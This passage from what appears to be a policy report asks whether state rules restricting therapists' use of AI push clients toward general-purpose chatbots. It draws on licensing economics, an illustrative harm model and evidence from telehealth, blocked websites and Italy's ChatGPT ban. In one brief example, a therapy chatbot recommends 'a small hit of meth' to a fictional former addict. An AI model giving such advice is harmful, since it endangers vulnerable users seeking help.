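Even if all four premises are true, they do not quite establish the critics' conclusion that the rule harms the people it is supposed to protect. They concern only the clients who move to chatbots, and the rule may help those who stay, for instance by keeping unreviewed AI advice out of their therapy. Critics also have to show that the clients who move lose more than the others gain.

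### The economics of minimum standards

Economists asked who loses from licensing long before chatbots existed. Hayne Leland's 1979 paper explains how a minimum standard can help in markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose clients would pay $150 for a session with a good therapist and $60 for one with a poor therapist, but cannot tell them apart. If half of all therapists are good, clients will pay about $105. Good therapists who could earn $120 elsewhere leave, and eventually clients pay $60 for poor therapy. If the state keeps poor therapists out, clients can safely pay more than $120, and the good therapists come back. But a client who can afford only $60 now gets no therapy.

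Leland showed that minimum standards raise welfare in some markets but not all. He also found that a profession setting its own standards is likely to set them too high. This finding is somewhat relevant to AI therapy laws because the National Association of Social Workers lobbied for the Illinois act, although legislators made the final decision.

In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, Carl Shapiro (1986) studied professionals who can do good work but may cut corners when clients won't notice. Training makes careful work easier, so professionals with more training do it more often, and clients pay for that training through higher prices. Shapiro concluded that licensing tends to benefit clients who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not. If clients can already see how much training a professional has, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better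 off. In another paper, he found that even the best quality standard generally excludes products that some consumers would like to buy. Even a well-chosen standard will therefore lead some clients to look elsewhere.

Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, points out that if licensing drives enough people to the black market or to do-it-yourself remedies, the average quality of what people use can fall. For example, when licensed electricians are expensive, some people do their own wiring and start fires. Chatbots strengthen Svorny's point because they make do-it-yourself advice much easier to get than it was in 1997.

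Evidence on licensing in general is mixed. In a report for the FTC, Cox and Foster found that licensing often raises prices and that many restrictions do not seem to improve quality. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some American states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduces the value workers and consumers get from an occupation by an average of 12 percent. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed services, which offset 80 percent of the price increase. The estimate does not come from doctors, lawyers or psychologists, because every state licenses them. Kleiner and Soltas also found that the effects look better where licensing is more common.

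The Illinois and Nevada laws also differ from the licensing in these models because they restrict a tool rather than changing training requirements. If AI saves therapists time without making therapy worse, restricting it raises costs with no benefit. But the restriction works much like Leland's minimum standard if AI makes therapy worse in ways that clients cannot see.

### Objections to the premises

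A rule on AI need not make therapy much scarcer or more expensive. Illinois lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, which probably account for much of the time AI can save them. The loss is clearer in services between sessions. Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054*, cite research on text messages that ask patients whether they have done their therapy homework. Patients who got the messages did more of it, but only if they received praise for finishing. AI could send such messages cheaply, but the praise might count as therapeutic communication, which the act bars AI from having with clients. Szoke and colleagues list other unclear cases, such as software that alerts a therapist to phrases linked to self-harm. Cautious therapists may avoid these uses even if a court would allow them.

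The premise that chatbots lie outside the rules is partly a legal claim, and lawyers dispute it. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) maintains that chatbots giving legal advice already violate unlicensed-practice law in most states. Product law can also affect the largest AI companies. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reports that OpenAI held ChatGPT Health back from Britain and the EU until it had worked through further compliance measures. But people there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions. Displacement depends on whether clients can reach a chatbot in practice, and in Illinois they can. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* notes that the act does not penalise people for seeking mental health answers from AI.

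The claim that clients move because of the rule is the hardest to establish. Chatbots cost little or nothing, answer immediately and have no waiting list, so they would have attracted many people anyway. In her interview with IGPA, Gerke said people were using therapy chatbots before Illinois acted because they were inexpensive and always available. Many of them had no therapist, so a rule on therapists' software would take nothing away from them. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey of high-income countries, in which between 35.5 and 50.3 percent of serious cases had gone without treatment in the previous year.

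Other people use a chatbot without leaving therapy. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who turn to ChatGPT for emotional support often already have experience of professional care, and that clients often do not tell their therapists they use it.

A rule on professionals can push clients to chatbots even when the clients give other reasons for switching. If a restriction makes therapy more expensive, a client who leaves will say he left because of the price, and he may never have heard of the restriction. Asking people why they use chatbots therefore cannot show how many moved because of a rule.

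Comparing similar places can give a better estimate of a rule's effect. Imagine that a state restricts therapists' use of AI, and that over the next year the share of therapy clients who take their problems to a chatbot rises from 20 to 35 percent. In a similar state without the rule, the share rises from 20 to 32 percent. Most of the increase in the first state would probably have happened anyway, and only the remaining 3 percentage points look like displacement. Blaming the rule for all 15 points would exaggerate its effect fivefold. This estimate assumes that, without the rule, the share would have risen equally in both states.

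Whether the chatbot serves clients worse depends on the service they lost, which was not necessarily good. When IDFPR (2025), the Illinois regulator, announced the act, it cited a therapy chatbot that had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. Someone who gave up that chatbot for ChatGPT might be no worse off. A client whose psychologist had chosen a well-tested tool and was monitoring its use would lose more.

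### How a rule can lead to more chatbot use

Clients can turn to chatbots on their own. If a psychologist is no longer allowed to assign an AI journaling exercise, a client might do the exercise with ChatGPT. If she also stays in therapy, she loses only the psychologist's supervision of the exercise, and a count of people who leave therapy would not include her.

A company can also withdraw an AI product made for one professional task. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that one such product, Ash, stopped people in Illinois from setting up profiles. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* says that the company behind one of the first mental health chatbots, probably Woebot, ended its main product in summer 2025 and named regulatory challenges as a key reason. Withdrawal affects every user, including those who would have stayed. But Ash left Illinois because of the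 state's ban on companies offering therapy, so its departure is not evidence about the effects of the separate limits on therapists.

Professionals may respond to strict rules by using AI tools that their employer or regulator has not approved. A therapist who is barred from using her clinic's approved software for treatment ideas could ask her personal ChatGPT account instead. Her client would stay with her and might not notice. But she might enter confidential details into a service the clinic has not checked, and she could not ask colleagues about the answer without admitting what she did. A strict rule could therefore make her use of AI less safe without reducing it.

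Each of these responses leaves different evidence. App companies announce withdrawals, and researchers can survey clients about chatbots, but therapists have good reason to hide unofficial use of AI.

### A simple model of when a rule does harm

The following illustrative model is original to this report, and its numbers are not estimates. It compares the harm to clients who give up a service with the benefit to those who keep it.

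A rule affects N clients and deters a share q of them from using a professional's service. The diversion rate, d, is the share of deterred clients who turn to a chatbot, while the rest get no help. Expected harm per client is r with the restricted service, u with the chatbot and z with no help. The rule reduces harm by g for each client who stays. The total change is:

**Change in harm = N[q(du + (1 − d)z − r) − (1 − q)g]**

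In a hypothetical group of 100,000 clients, the rule deters 20 percent from using the professional service. The harm rate per 1,000 people is 6 for those who use the service, 10 for those who use the chatbot and 4 for those who go without help. The rule prevents half a case of harm for every 1,000 clients who stay with the service.

Suppose that half of the 20,000 deterred clients turn to the chatbot. Without the rule, the service would have harmed 120 of the 20,000. With the rule, the chatbot harms 100 of the 10,000 who use it, and going without help harms 40 of the other 10,000, a total of 140, which is 20 more. Among the 80,000 clients who stay, the rule prevents 40 cases of harm. Overall, the rule reduces the number of people harmed by 20, even though all four premises are true and 10,000 clients have moved to a more dangerous source of advice.

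If 80 percent of the deterred clients turn to the chatbot, the rule instead increases total harm. The chatbot harms 160 people and going without help harms 16, together 56 more than the service would have harmed. The rule still prevents harm to 40 of the clients who stay, so the net increase is 16 people.

With these numbers, the formula simplifies to 120d − 80. Harm falls if d is below two-thirds and rises if it is above. Changing only g, the benefit to each client who stays, moves that threshold a long way:

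| Cases prevented per 1,000 clients who stay (g) | When the rule increases total harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | If more than one-third of deterred clients turn to the chatbot |
| 0.5 | If more than two-thirds do |
| 1 | Never; it breaks even if all of them do |

The value of g could be zero if the rule forbids something that therapists were already doing safely. It could be negative if therapists turn to unofficial use that is riskier than what the rule forbade. A diversion rate is therefore not enough to judge a rule without an estimate of how the rule affects the clients who stay.

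The example favours the rule by assuming that going without help harms 4 clients in 1,000, fewer than the service does. That may be realistic for mild problems. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws, told Shastri that "not everybody who's feeling sad needs a therapist". It is much less plausible for someone with severe depression. If going without help harmed 8 clients in 1,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the rule would break even if nobody turned to the chatbot and do net harm if anyone did.

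The model also treats all clients alike. If a rule mostly deters people with little money and serious problems, averages will understate the harm to them.

### The same argument against product rules

The argument can also apply to rules on products. A product rule that makes purpose-built tools scarcer but doesn't restrict general-purpose chatbots can push people toward those chatbots.

Ash's withdrawal from Britain is an example. Slingshot removed the app in January 2026 because the company was uncertain whether British rules would treat Ash as a medical device or a wellness product. No rule on therapists was involved. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of the former British users who responded to a survey had since used general-purpose AI for emotional support. Slingshot employed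 most of the researchers, only 5.3 percent of the people they invited responded, and the survey cannot show how many would have used ChatGPT anyway.

### Whether a licence, a claim or a function triggers the rule

Rules on professionals and rules on products can therefore both lead to displacement. Displacement may depend more on what triggers a rule, because the trigger determines which alternatives the rule does not cover. The trigger can be a person holding a licence, a company making a certain claim, or a product performing a certain function.

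Rules on licence holders do not cover clients who use a chatbot alone, and they can also leave out some professionals. The Illinois act's limits on AI do not cover doctors, so a client who wants AI-assisted therapy could in principle switch from a psychologist to a psychiatrist. Chambers (2025), in *Illinois' new AI therapy ban has a loophole*, writes that the state medical society appears to have objected to including doctors.

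A company can escape a rule about claims by changing its wording. The chatbot company Earkick adopted the word "therapist" after users put it in their reviews, so that its app would show up in searches. Shastri reports that in September 2025 the company dropped therapy and medical terms, changing its description of the chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". General-purpose assistants need not claim to offer therapy at all. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that bans like Illinois's do not address people who seek support from ChatGPT and Character.AI.

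A chatbot's name can determine whether a rule about claims covers it. Stanford HAI distinguishes general-purpose models from personas, which are the same kind of model with instructions to play a role. Its examples include CounselorGPT on ChatGPT and Trauma Therapist on Character.AI. A rule about claims could cover Trauma Therapist because of its name, but a user might get similar answers by asking an ordinary chatbot, which the rule does not cover, to behave like a trauma therapist.

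A rule based on function would apply to both. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) found that language models regularly function as mental health tools, however their developers label them. That is a good reason to look at what people use a chatbot for. Nevada's law bans AI programmed to provide professional care and also forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide it (DLA Piper, 2025). The first ban depends on what the company set out to build, so it is not purely a rule based on function.

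These triggers do not match the division between licensing and product regulation. Unlicensed-practice law is part of the licensing system, but its ban on doing reserved work depends on function. Medical device law regulates products, but it often depends on what the maker claims. If a state moved from regulating therapists to regulating therapy apps, but covered only apps that claim to offer therapy, clients could still turn to chatbots that make no such claim.

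A function rule that covered ChatGPT would stop clients from turning to it, but it could not make therapists available. In the model, d would fall and more of the deterred clients would get no help, which reduces harm only if no help is safer than the chatbot. The rule would also take the chatbot away from people who never had a therapist, whom the model omits because it counts only clients of the restricted service.

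## What telehealth and other restricted services show

Long before states restricted AI in therapy, other rules limited what licensed professionals and law-abiding companies could offer, and researchers sometimes measured where the customers went. The best measurements are of websites, because researchers can observe what people search for and visit after they lose access to a site. Patients who leave a clinician are much harder to follow.

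### Licences that stop at the state border

American states generally treat care as taking place where the patient is. An Ohio psychologist who sees a student by video needs an Ohio licence while he lives there, and permission from Michigan once he moves there for university. This gives Michigan's board, which exists to protect people in Michigan, authority over anyone who treats them. If an Ohio licence were enough, a student harmed in Michigan would have to rely on Ohio's board to investigate.

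When the pandemic began in 2020, states waived or loosened this requirement so that patients could see out-of-state clinicians by phone or video. Most of the waivers later lapsed. Interstate compacts, which are agreements between states about each other's professionals, now provide some of the same access. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact gives doctors a faster way to obtain a separate licence in each member state. PSYPACT, a compact for psychologists, goes further by allowing psychologists with its authorisation to treat clients by video in other member states without getting a licence in each one.

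A patient who lost an out-of-state therapist when a waiver lapsed could travel, switch to a local therapist, go without, or turn to someone unlicensed. Some patients drove across a state border and took the video call in a parked car. Insurance claims can show how many patients found a new therapist, but they are much less informative about the rest. If 1,000 patients lose their therapists and 600 later appear in the claims with new ones, the other 400 may have recovered, given up, paid a therapist in cash, or started confiding in a chatbot. Claims data alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, and so cannot give the diversion rate.

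Timing is another limitation, because many waivers ended in 2021 and 2022 and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Even a complete record of what those patients did would be weak evidence of how many would choose a chatbot today.

### The in-person rule for controlled drugs

Some rules require a clinician to see the patient in person as well as hold the right licence. Texas had such a rule for veterinarians, but the court in *Hines v. Pardue* ruled that the state could not enforce it against Ronald Hines's emails. Federal law has a similar rule for prescribing controlled drugs, which include opioids, stimulants and many sedatives.

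The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 is named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him in person. According to a rule the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) published this December, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), the Act generally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a clinician prescribes a controlled drug over the internet. Congress allowed several exceptions for telemedicine, including one for clinicians who hold a special registration.

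For 18 years the DEA did not create that registration. In March 2020 it temporarily let clinicians prescribe without the in-person visit, and it then extended this permission four times, according to DEA (2026). The new rule finally sets up the registration and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has two levels:

- The basic registration covers drugs in Schedules III to V, such as buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, and benzodiazepines, which treat anxiety.
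- The advanced registration adds Schedule II, the most tightly controlled drugs that doctors may prescribe, including stimulants such as Adderall. Kuntz (2026), in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, lists the seven specialties that qualify, among them psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology.

Clinicians also need a DEA registration for each state where they have such patients, which costs $55 every three years, and must check state databases of controlled prescriptions. The rule does not override state law, so nurse practitioners remain bound by state limits on their scope of practice. Clinicians who have already examined a patient in person do not need the special registration for that patient.

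The fees are too small to drive many clinicians away. The limit on specialties could matter more, because a family doctor who prescribes stimulants by video to patients she has never met will have to see them in person or stop. Nobody can observe that effect yet, because the temporary permission lasts until 15 August 2027, and clinicians who apply by then may continue while they wait for a decision.

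The DEA has had to guess what patients would do if they lost access. DEA (2025) cited the risk of a backlog of in-person appointments as one reason for extending the permission for 2026. The agency expected many patients to look for another regulated service, which is plausible for a drug that requires a prescription, since chatbots cannot prescribe outside experiments such as Utah's. From January 2028, pharmacies must report data on prescriptions issued under the new registrations. Those reports will help the DEA track patients who keep their prescriptions but will not cover those who lose them.

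The DEA had also proposed requiring telemedicine platforms to register, but dropped this from the final rule. The new requirements therefore fall mainly on prescribers and hardly affect the companies that recruit and pay them and design their software.

### Done Global and the warning about counterfeit pills

Done Global, a Californian company, sold subscriptions to online treatment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing Adderall and conspiring to commit health care fraud (Department of Justice, *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Convicted*, 2025). In July 2026 a court sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two. Prosecutors said Ruthia He had used the company's technology, pay structure and clinical protocols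 to distribute more than 37 million pills unlawfully (Department of Justice, *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Sentenced*, 2026).

On 13 June 2024, the day the government announced the indictment, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent clinicians an urgent advisory, *Disrupted Access to Prescription Stimulant Medications* (2024). The agency estimated that a disruption at the company could affect as many as 30,000 to 50,000 adults. Several stimulants were already in short supply, so even patients who found a new doctor might struggle to fill a prescription. The CDC feared that some patients would buy pills illegally, and it cited DEA laboratory tests in which seven out of ten seized pills contained a lethal dose of fentanyl.

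This advisory forecast displacement and is not proof that it happened. The CDC wrote that patients "might" look outside the regulated system and that the effect on them was still unknown. Its estimate counts people who could have lost their care, so it does not show how many bought counterfeit pills. The convictions are not proof of displacement either, because the trial was about what the executives had done, not where their patients went afterwards.

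Researchers could investigate that by linking Done's patient records to overdose records and state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. They would compare Done's patients with similar patients at clinics that stayed open. A patient who got Adderall from a new doctor would show up in the prescription data. A patient who no longer appeared there might have stopped taking stimulants or might be buying them illegally, so researchers would also need to interview some of these patients.

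Losing their prescriptions would also have affected Done's patients differently. Many presumably had ADHD and needed Adderall, and the CDC associates untreated ADHD with car crashes, drug problems and suicide. But the convictions imply that others received Adderall without a legitimate medical reason. Ending their prescriptions might have helped them, unless they then bought pills from a dealer. An average across all 50,000 patients would hide these differences.

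The Done case is a poor guide to how many therapy clients would turn to a chatbot. Buying stimulants illegally costs money, risks arrest and can be fatal, which must deter most patients. Asking ChatGPT for advice is legal, can be free and is far less likely to kill anyone. If a rule on therapists diverts people to chatbots, it will probably divert a larger share than Done's closure did, but harm each of them much less.

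### People who do the work themselves

Clients can also do the work themselves instead of hiring a professional. Carroll and Gaston (1981), in *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received*, compared American states and found more accidental electrocutions where electricians' licensing was stricter. In *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, written for a group that campaigns for free markets, Stokes gives the same explanation as Svorny, that more people do their own wiring when electricians are expensive.

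The comparison is suggestive, but states with strict licensing may differ from others in ways that affect how many people are electrocuted, such as having older houses, more farms or more construction. Legislators might also have tightened licensing because many people were already dying. And a count of electrocutions includes people who were not doing home wiring, such as a roofer who touches a power line. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to know how many victims were unlicensed people working on their own homes. They would also want to see whether such deaths rose after a state tightened its rules, compared with states that did not.

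Stokes adds that states with stricter dental licensing have worse dental hygiene "for the same basic reason". The mechanism seems different, though, because most people who can't afford a dentist go without care rather than treat themselves. The distinction matters for AI because, for many kinds of advice, people who would once have gone without can now use a chatbot to try to solve the problem themselves, as people do with wiring.

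*Life limbs and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) examines whether licensing electricians is related to their injuries at work. These injuries mostly happen to people who do the job for a living, so they don't show how licensing affects householders who do their own electrical work. Strict licensing might make electricians safer while leading more amateurs to hurt themselves.

Licensing can also save lives. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began to require licences for midwives at different times. The economist D. Mark Anderson and his colleagues (2020) compared the change in maternal deaths after each law with the change in places that had not yet passed one. They estimated that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. This design is more convincing than a single comparison between states, because a permanent difference, such as one state being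 poorer, cannot explain a drop that begins when the law does.

Families who could no longer hire an unlicensed midwife had alternatives too, including relatives and neighbours. If some of them chose worse help, the benefits of licensing still outweighed the harm. But midwife licensing laws set a standard for entering the profession, which the AI rules in Illinois and Nevada do not. A closer parallel would be a rule that therapists must show they can use AI safely before using it with clients.

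### Blocked websites and where their visitors went

Since January 2023, about half of American states have passed laws requiring pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. The websites responded differently, so researchers can see what people do when a rule restricts only some suppliers in practice. Pornhub, the largest, blocked all visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. XVideos and XNXX, its main competitors, ignored the laws. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, where American states have trouble enforcing their laws.

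Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied Google searches. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one, to estimate how searches would have changed anyway. They had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, and they repeated the analysis with many other reasonable methods to check that the results held. Three months after the laws passed:

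- searches for the largest website that complied had fallen by 51 percent
- searches for the largest website that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent
- searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, had risen by 23.6 percent

Each percentage has a different starting point, so the two figures don't show that almost everyone who left the first website went to the second. If the compliant website had 100 searches and its competitor had 40, the first lost 51 and the second gained only about 19. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, although Lang and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated.

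*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measures the time people spent on the websites, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users between 2022 and 2024. It compares users in states where Pornhub had shut with users in states where it was still open. A panel member's recorded location does not change when they switch on a VPN, so the records also capture visits that Google's data would assign to the wrong state.

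Before the laws, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult websites. About half of that time was on websites that never complied, so the laws had no direct effect on it. Brown and colleagues estimated what happened to the other 2.39 minutes:

| What happened to time on websites that complied | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the same websites, apparently through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
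| Moved to websites that did not comply | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

This is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured diversion rate, although it counts minutes instead of people. Of the time that left the compliant websites, half moved to a less regulated website and half stopped. If VPN use also counts as escaping the rule, about 80 percent of the affected time escaped it. Whether to count it depends on the harm that legislators want to prevent, because someone who reaches Pornhub through a VPN sees the same videos as before but avoids the age check.

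The researchers detected no meaningful shift to obscure websites outside the top 25. Nearly all the time users shifted went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already popular. By analogy, a client who loses a therapy app may be more likely to open ChatGPT than to search for an unknown therapy bot with no safeguards.

These numbers have several limitations. Nobody in the panel was under 18, although the laws exist to protect children. The records exclude private browsing, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. The researchers inferred VPN use from continued visits to blocked websites, and some of those visits may have reached only the page announcing the block. They followed users for about two months after each shutdown, which was long enough to see the effect settle but not to see whether habits changed over years.

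Pornhub's withdrawal is more like Ash's departure from Illinois than like the limits on therapists, because Pornhub and Ash both stopped serving a whole state. But one pornography website is a much closer substitute for another than ChatGPT is for a therapist, or perhaps even for Ash, so the share of users who switched could easily be different.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A government could try to prevent displacement by restricting the chatbots too. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023, though over privacy concerns rather than to prevent displacement.

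*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers the first week of the ban. It estimates that the ban raised Italian searches for VPNs by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, barely changed. But the number of Italians using Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth.

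Kreitmeir and Raschky then compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the block on ChatGPT, then recovered. The researchers think these developers lost time finding a way around the block and then returned to normal. The VPN searches fit that explanation, but the other measures of output showed no clear change, and neither did developers who listed no organisation. The researchers also could not see whether any particular developer got back into ChatGPT.

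Later research supports the general picture but doesn't fill that gap. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that VPN searches in Italy returned to their earlier level once the ban ended, which makes it more likely that the ban had caused the rise. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) examined scientific preprints and found that researchers in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited generally used it more for writing than researchers elsewhere. This comparison has a weakness similar to Carroll and Gaston's. Scientists in those countries may need more help with English, for instance, and so might use ChatGPT heavily regardless of the rules.

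The Italian ban provides little evidence about whether therapy clients would switch to chatbots, because it restricted the chatbot, not professionals. It is more relevant to a rule based on function, which would cover ChatGPT along with therapy apps. Some users would be determined to get around such a rule, at least among people who rely on a chatbot for their work. An anxious person who wants to talk at night might be less willing to install a VPN, or might open another chatbot that the authorities had not yet blocked. Both options are easier now than in 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious rivals.

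### When displacement is likely to be large

Rules are likely to push more people to a substitute when it is free, immediate and hard for the authorities to stop. The cases differ on all three conditions.

| Restricted service | Less regulated substitute | Cost | Delay | How hard it is to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants prescribed by video | Illegal pills | Money, and the risk of arrest or poisoning | Time to find a seller | Hard, though police can arrest sellers |
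| Licensed electricians | Doing one's own wiring | Materials, and the risk of injury | Hours of work | Hard, because it happens in private homes |
| Adult websites that comply | Websites that do not | Usually free | Seconds | Hard if the company is abroad |
| A therapy app, or AI that a therapist supervises | A general-purpose chatbot | Free or cheap | Seconds | Conversations are private, but the company is easy to find |

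General-purpose chatbots clearly meet the first two conditions. They are also easier to use than the substitutes in the website cases. A client in Illinois can ask ChatGPT about anxiety without using a VPN or going to a company that is breaking the law, and many clients already have the app on their phones.

Chatbots only partly meet the third condition. Regulators cannot monitor millions of private conversations, but they can easily locate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have much more to lose in the United States than a Czech pornography company. State legislators could therefore extend their laws to these companies' general-purpose chatbots. Models that people download and run on their own computers would be harder to control, because no company has to keep providing the service.

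People in the website studies were also looking for the same thing from a different supplier. A therapist offers things a chatbot cannot, such as a diagnosis that an insurer will accept or a relationship with someone who notices when the client stops coming. Clients who value these will have less reason to leave. But a client can also add a chatbot while keeping the therapist, whereas a person can watch only one website at a time.

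Finally, clients will look for a substitute only if they notice that they have lost something. Everyone who tried to open Pornhub in a state where it was blocked knew at once that it was unavailable. A client in Nevada may never learn that his psychologist has stopped checking her treatment ideas with AI, in which case he has no new reason to open ChatGPT. Limits on therapists' behind-the-scenes use of AI are therefore likely to displace fewer people than a rule that removes an app such as Ash from their phones.

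## Evidence on clients, professionals and vendors since 2025

If rules push people towards general-purpose chatbots, we would expect clients to take more of their problems to chatbots, companies to withdraw purpose-built tools, and professionals to use AI unofficially. Research on clients has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it counts chatbot users and offers little evidence of why they started.

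### How many people ask chatbots for help

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. They came from two panels that recruit households at random, so they should represent English-speaking young people with internet access fairly well. The survey asked if they had ever turned to generative AI for "advice or help" when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About 13 percent had, which corresponds to 5.4 million people. The share was 22 percent among those aged 18 to 21, though only 147 people in that group answered.

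The team ran a similar survey in November 2025. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, report that 19.2 percent of 1,009 respondents had asked a chatbot for such advice. Some of the increase may come from changes to the survey, which added "stressed" to the question's list of feelings and named more products, including Character.AI.

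Regular use does not seem to have grown. The share of users who asked for advice at least monthly fell from 65.5 percent in the first survey to 42.8 percent in the second. As a share of all young people, these regular users went from 8.6 percent to 8.2 percent. The increase therefore came from people who ask less than once a month.

Rules on therapists can explain very little of the national increase. By November 2025, only Illinois and Nevada had restricted therapists' use of AI, and about 5 percent of Americans live there.

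Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. In a typical week, 35 percent used AI on at least one day "to discuss or deal with" mental health concerns. This figure does not describe the whole country, because the respondents came from a commercial panel of people paid to take online surveys. An unusually high share, 70 percent, had seen a mental health professional at some time.

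The adults mostly seem to have meant general-purpose tools. When they were asked to name up to three sources they usually turn to, 343 chose generative AI tools and 111 chose mental health chatbots. This fits the studies of blocked websites, in which people moved to large, familiar alternatives.

Estimates from other surveys vary just as widely. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites figures from roughly 25 to 50 percent. Some cover the general public in Germany and Britain, while others cover Americans who already use chatbots, so the higher figures partly reflect who answered.

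### Why chat logs give much lower figures

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Researchers can avoid that problem by reading conversations, but they then have to decide which ones concern mental health. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They counted them in two ways:

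- The narrow definition required a real person who was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. It covered 0.21 percent of conversations.
- The broad definition included any conversation that touched on mental health, even if nobody was asking for help. It covered 4.90 percent.

A student who wants help with an essay about depression would count only under the broad definition. McBain and colleagues argue that such differences in definition explain why some public estimates describe rare crises and others describe widespread use.

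The broad figure may also include many conversations flagged by mistake. When the researchers checked the model against 370 conversations that people had read, it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the unrelated ones. At that rate, errors alone would produce about 31,000 flagged conversations in the full collection, slightly more than the 30,394 in the broad count. The check was small, so the true error rate could be much lower, but the broad figure of 4.90 percent is not a reliable minimum. WildChat also contains only conversations that users agreed to make public, which probably discouraged them from sharing private troubles.

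Company data are in a similar range. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, 1.9 percent of which were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic found that roughly 6 percent of a million Claude conversations in March and April 2026 involved personal guidance, a broader category.

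These percentages are consistent with the surveys, which measure the share of people who use chatbots for a given purpose rather than the share of conversations. Someone who has 100 conversations with ChatGPT in a month, two of them about anxiety, would count in a survey as a person who uses it for anxiety, but only 2% of their conversations in the logs would be about anxiety. The diversion rate is a share of people, so surveys are closer to what a test of displacement needs. Logs are better for measuring how much those people rely on the chatbot.

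### Instead of a professional, alongside one or before one

Displacement occurs only if people use a chatbot instead of a professional. Ueda and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence. They asked AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they now went more or less often.

| Contact with a professional | Weekly AI users | Go less often since starting to use AI | Go more often |
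|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing one now | 172 (27%) | 15.7% | 25.6% |
| Only in the past | 339 (53%) | 34.8% | 8.6% |
| Never | 127 (20%) | Not asked | Not asked |

Overall, 28.4 percent of those who answered saw a therapist less often, 14.3 percent went more often and 57.3 percent reported no change. Among people currently in care, more had increased their visits than reduced them. But this group leaves out the clearest cases of substitution, since anyone who had stopped seeing a therapist altogether because of ChatGPT would be in the second row.

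The second row is hard to interpret. It includes people whose therapy ended naturally and who may truthfully report fewer visits since they began using AI. Some people in that row said they go more often, although they no longer see anyone. They may have been describing an earlier period or misunderstood the question.

About half of the 83 heaviest users saw professionals less often. Long conversations with a chatbot may have replaced therapy, or people who lost a therapist may have started spending hours with a chatbot. Ueda and colleagues say their survey cannot establish which came first. The 28.4 percent figure suggests that some clients find a chatbot a close enough substitute to reduce their visits, which is a condition for displacement. It is not a diversion rate, because the respondents were not reacting to a rule.

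In the November 2025 survey, 27.7 percent of young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had used a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17 percent of those who had not. This does not show that seeing a doctor leads to chatbot use, because people with more serious problems are likely to try both.

The same figures imply that only about three in ten of the young chatbot users had recently talked to a doctor. The rest were not necessarily avoiding doctors, since some probably had ordinary bad moods and others may have needed care they could not get. The survey did not cover diagnoses, so its data do not distinguish these groups.

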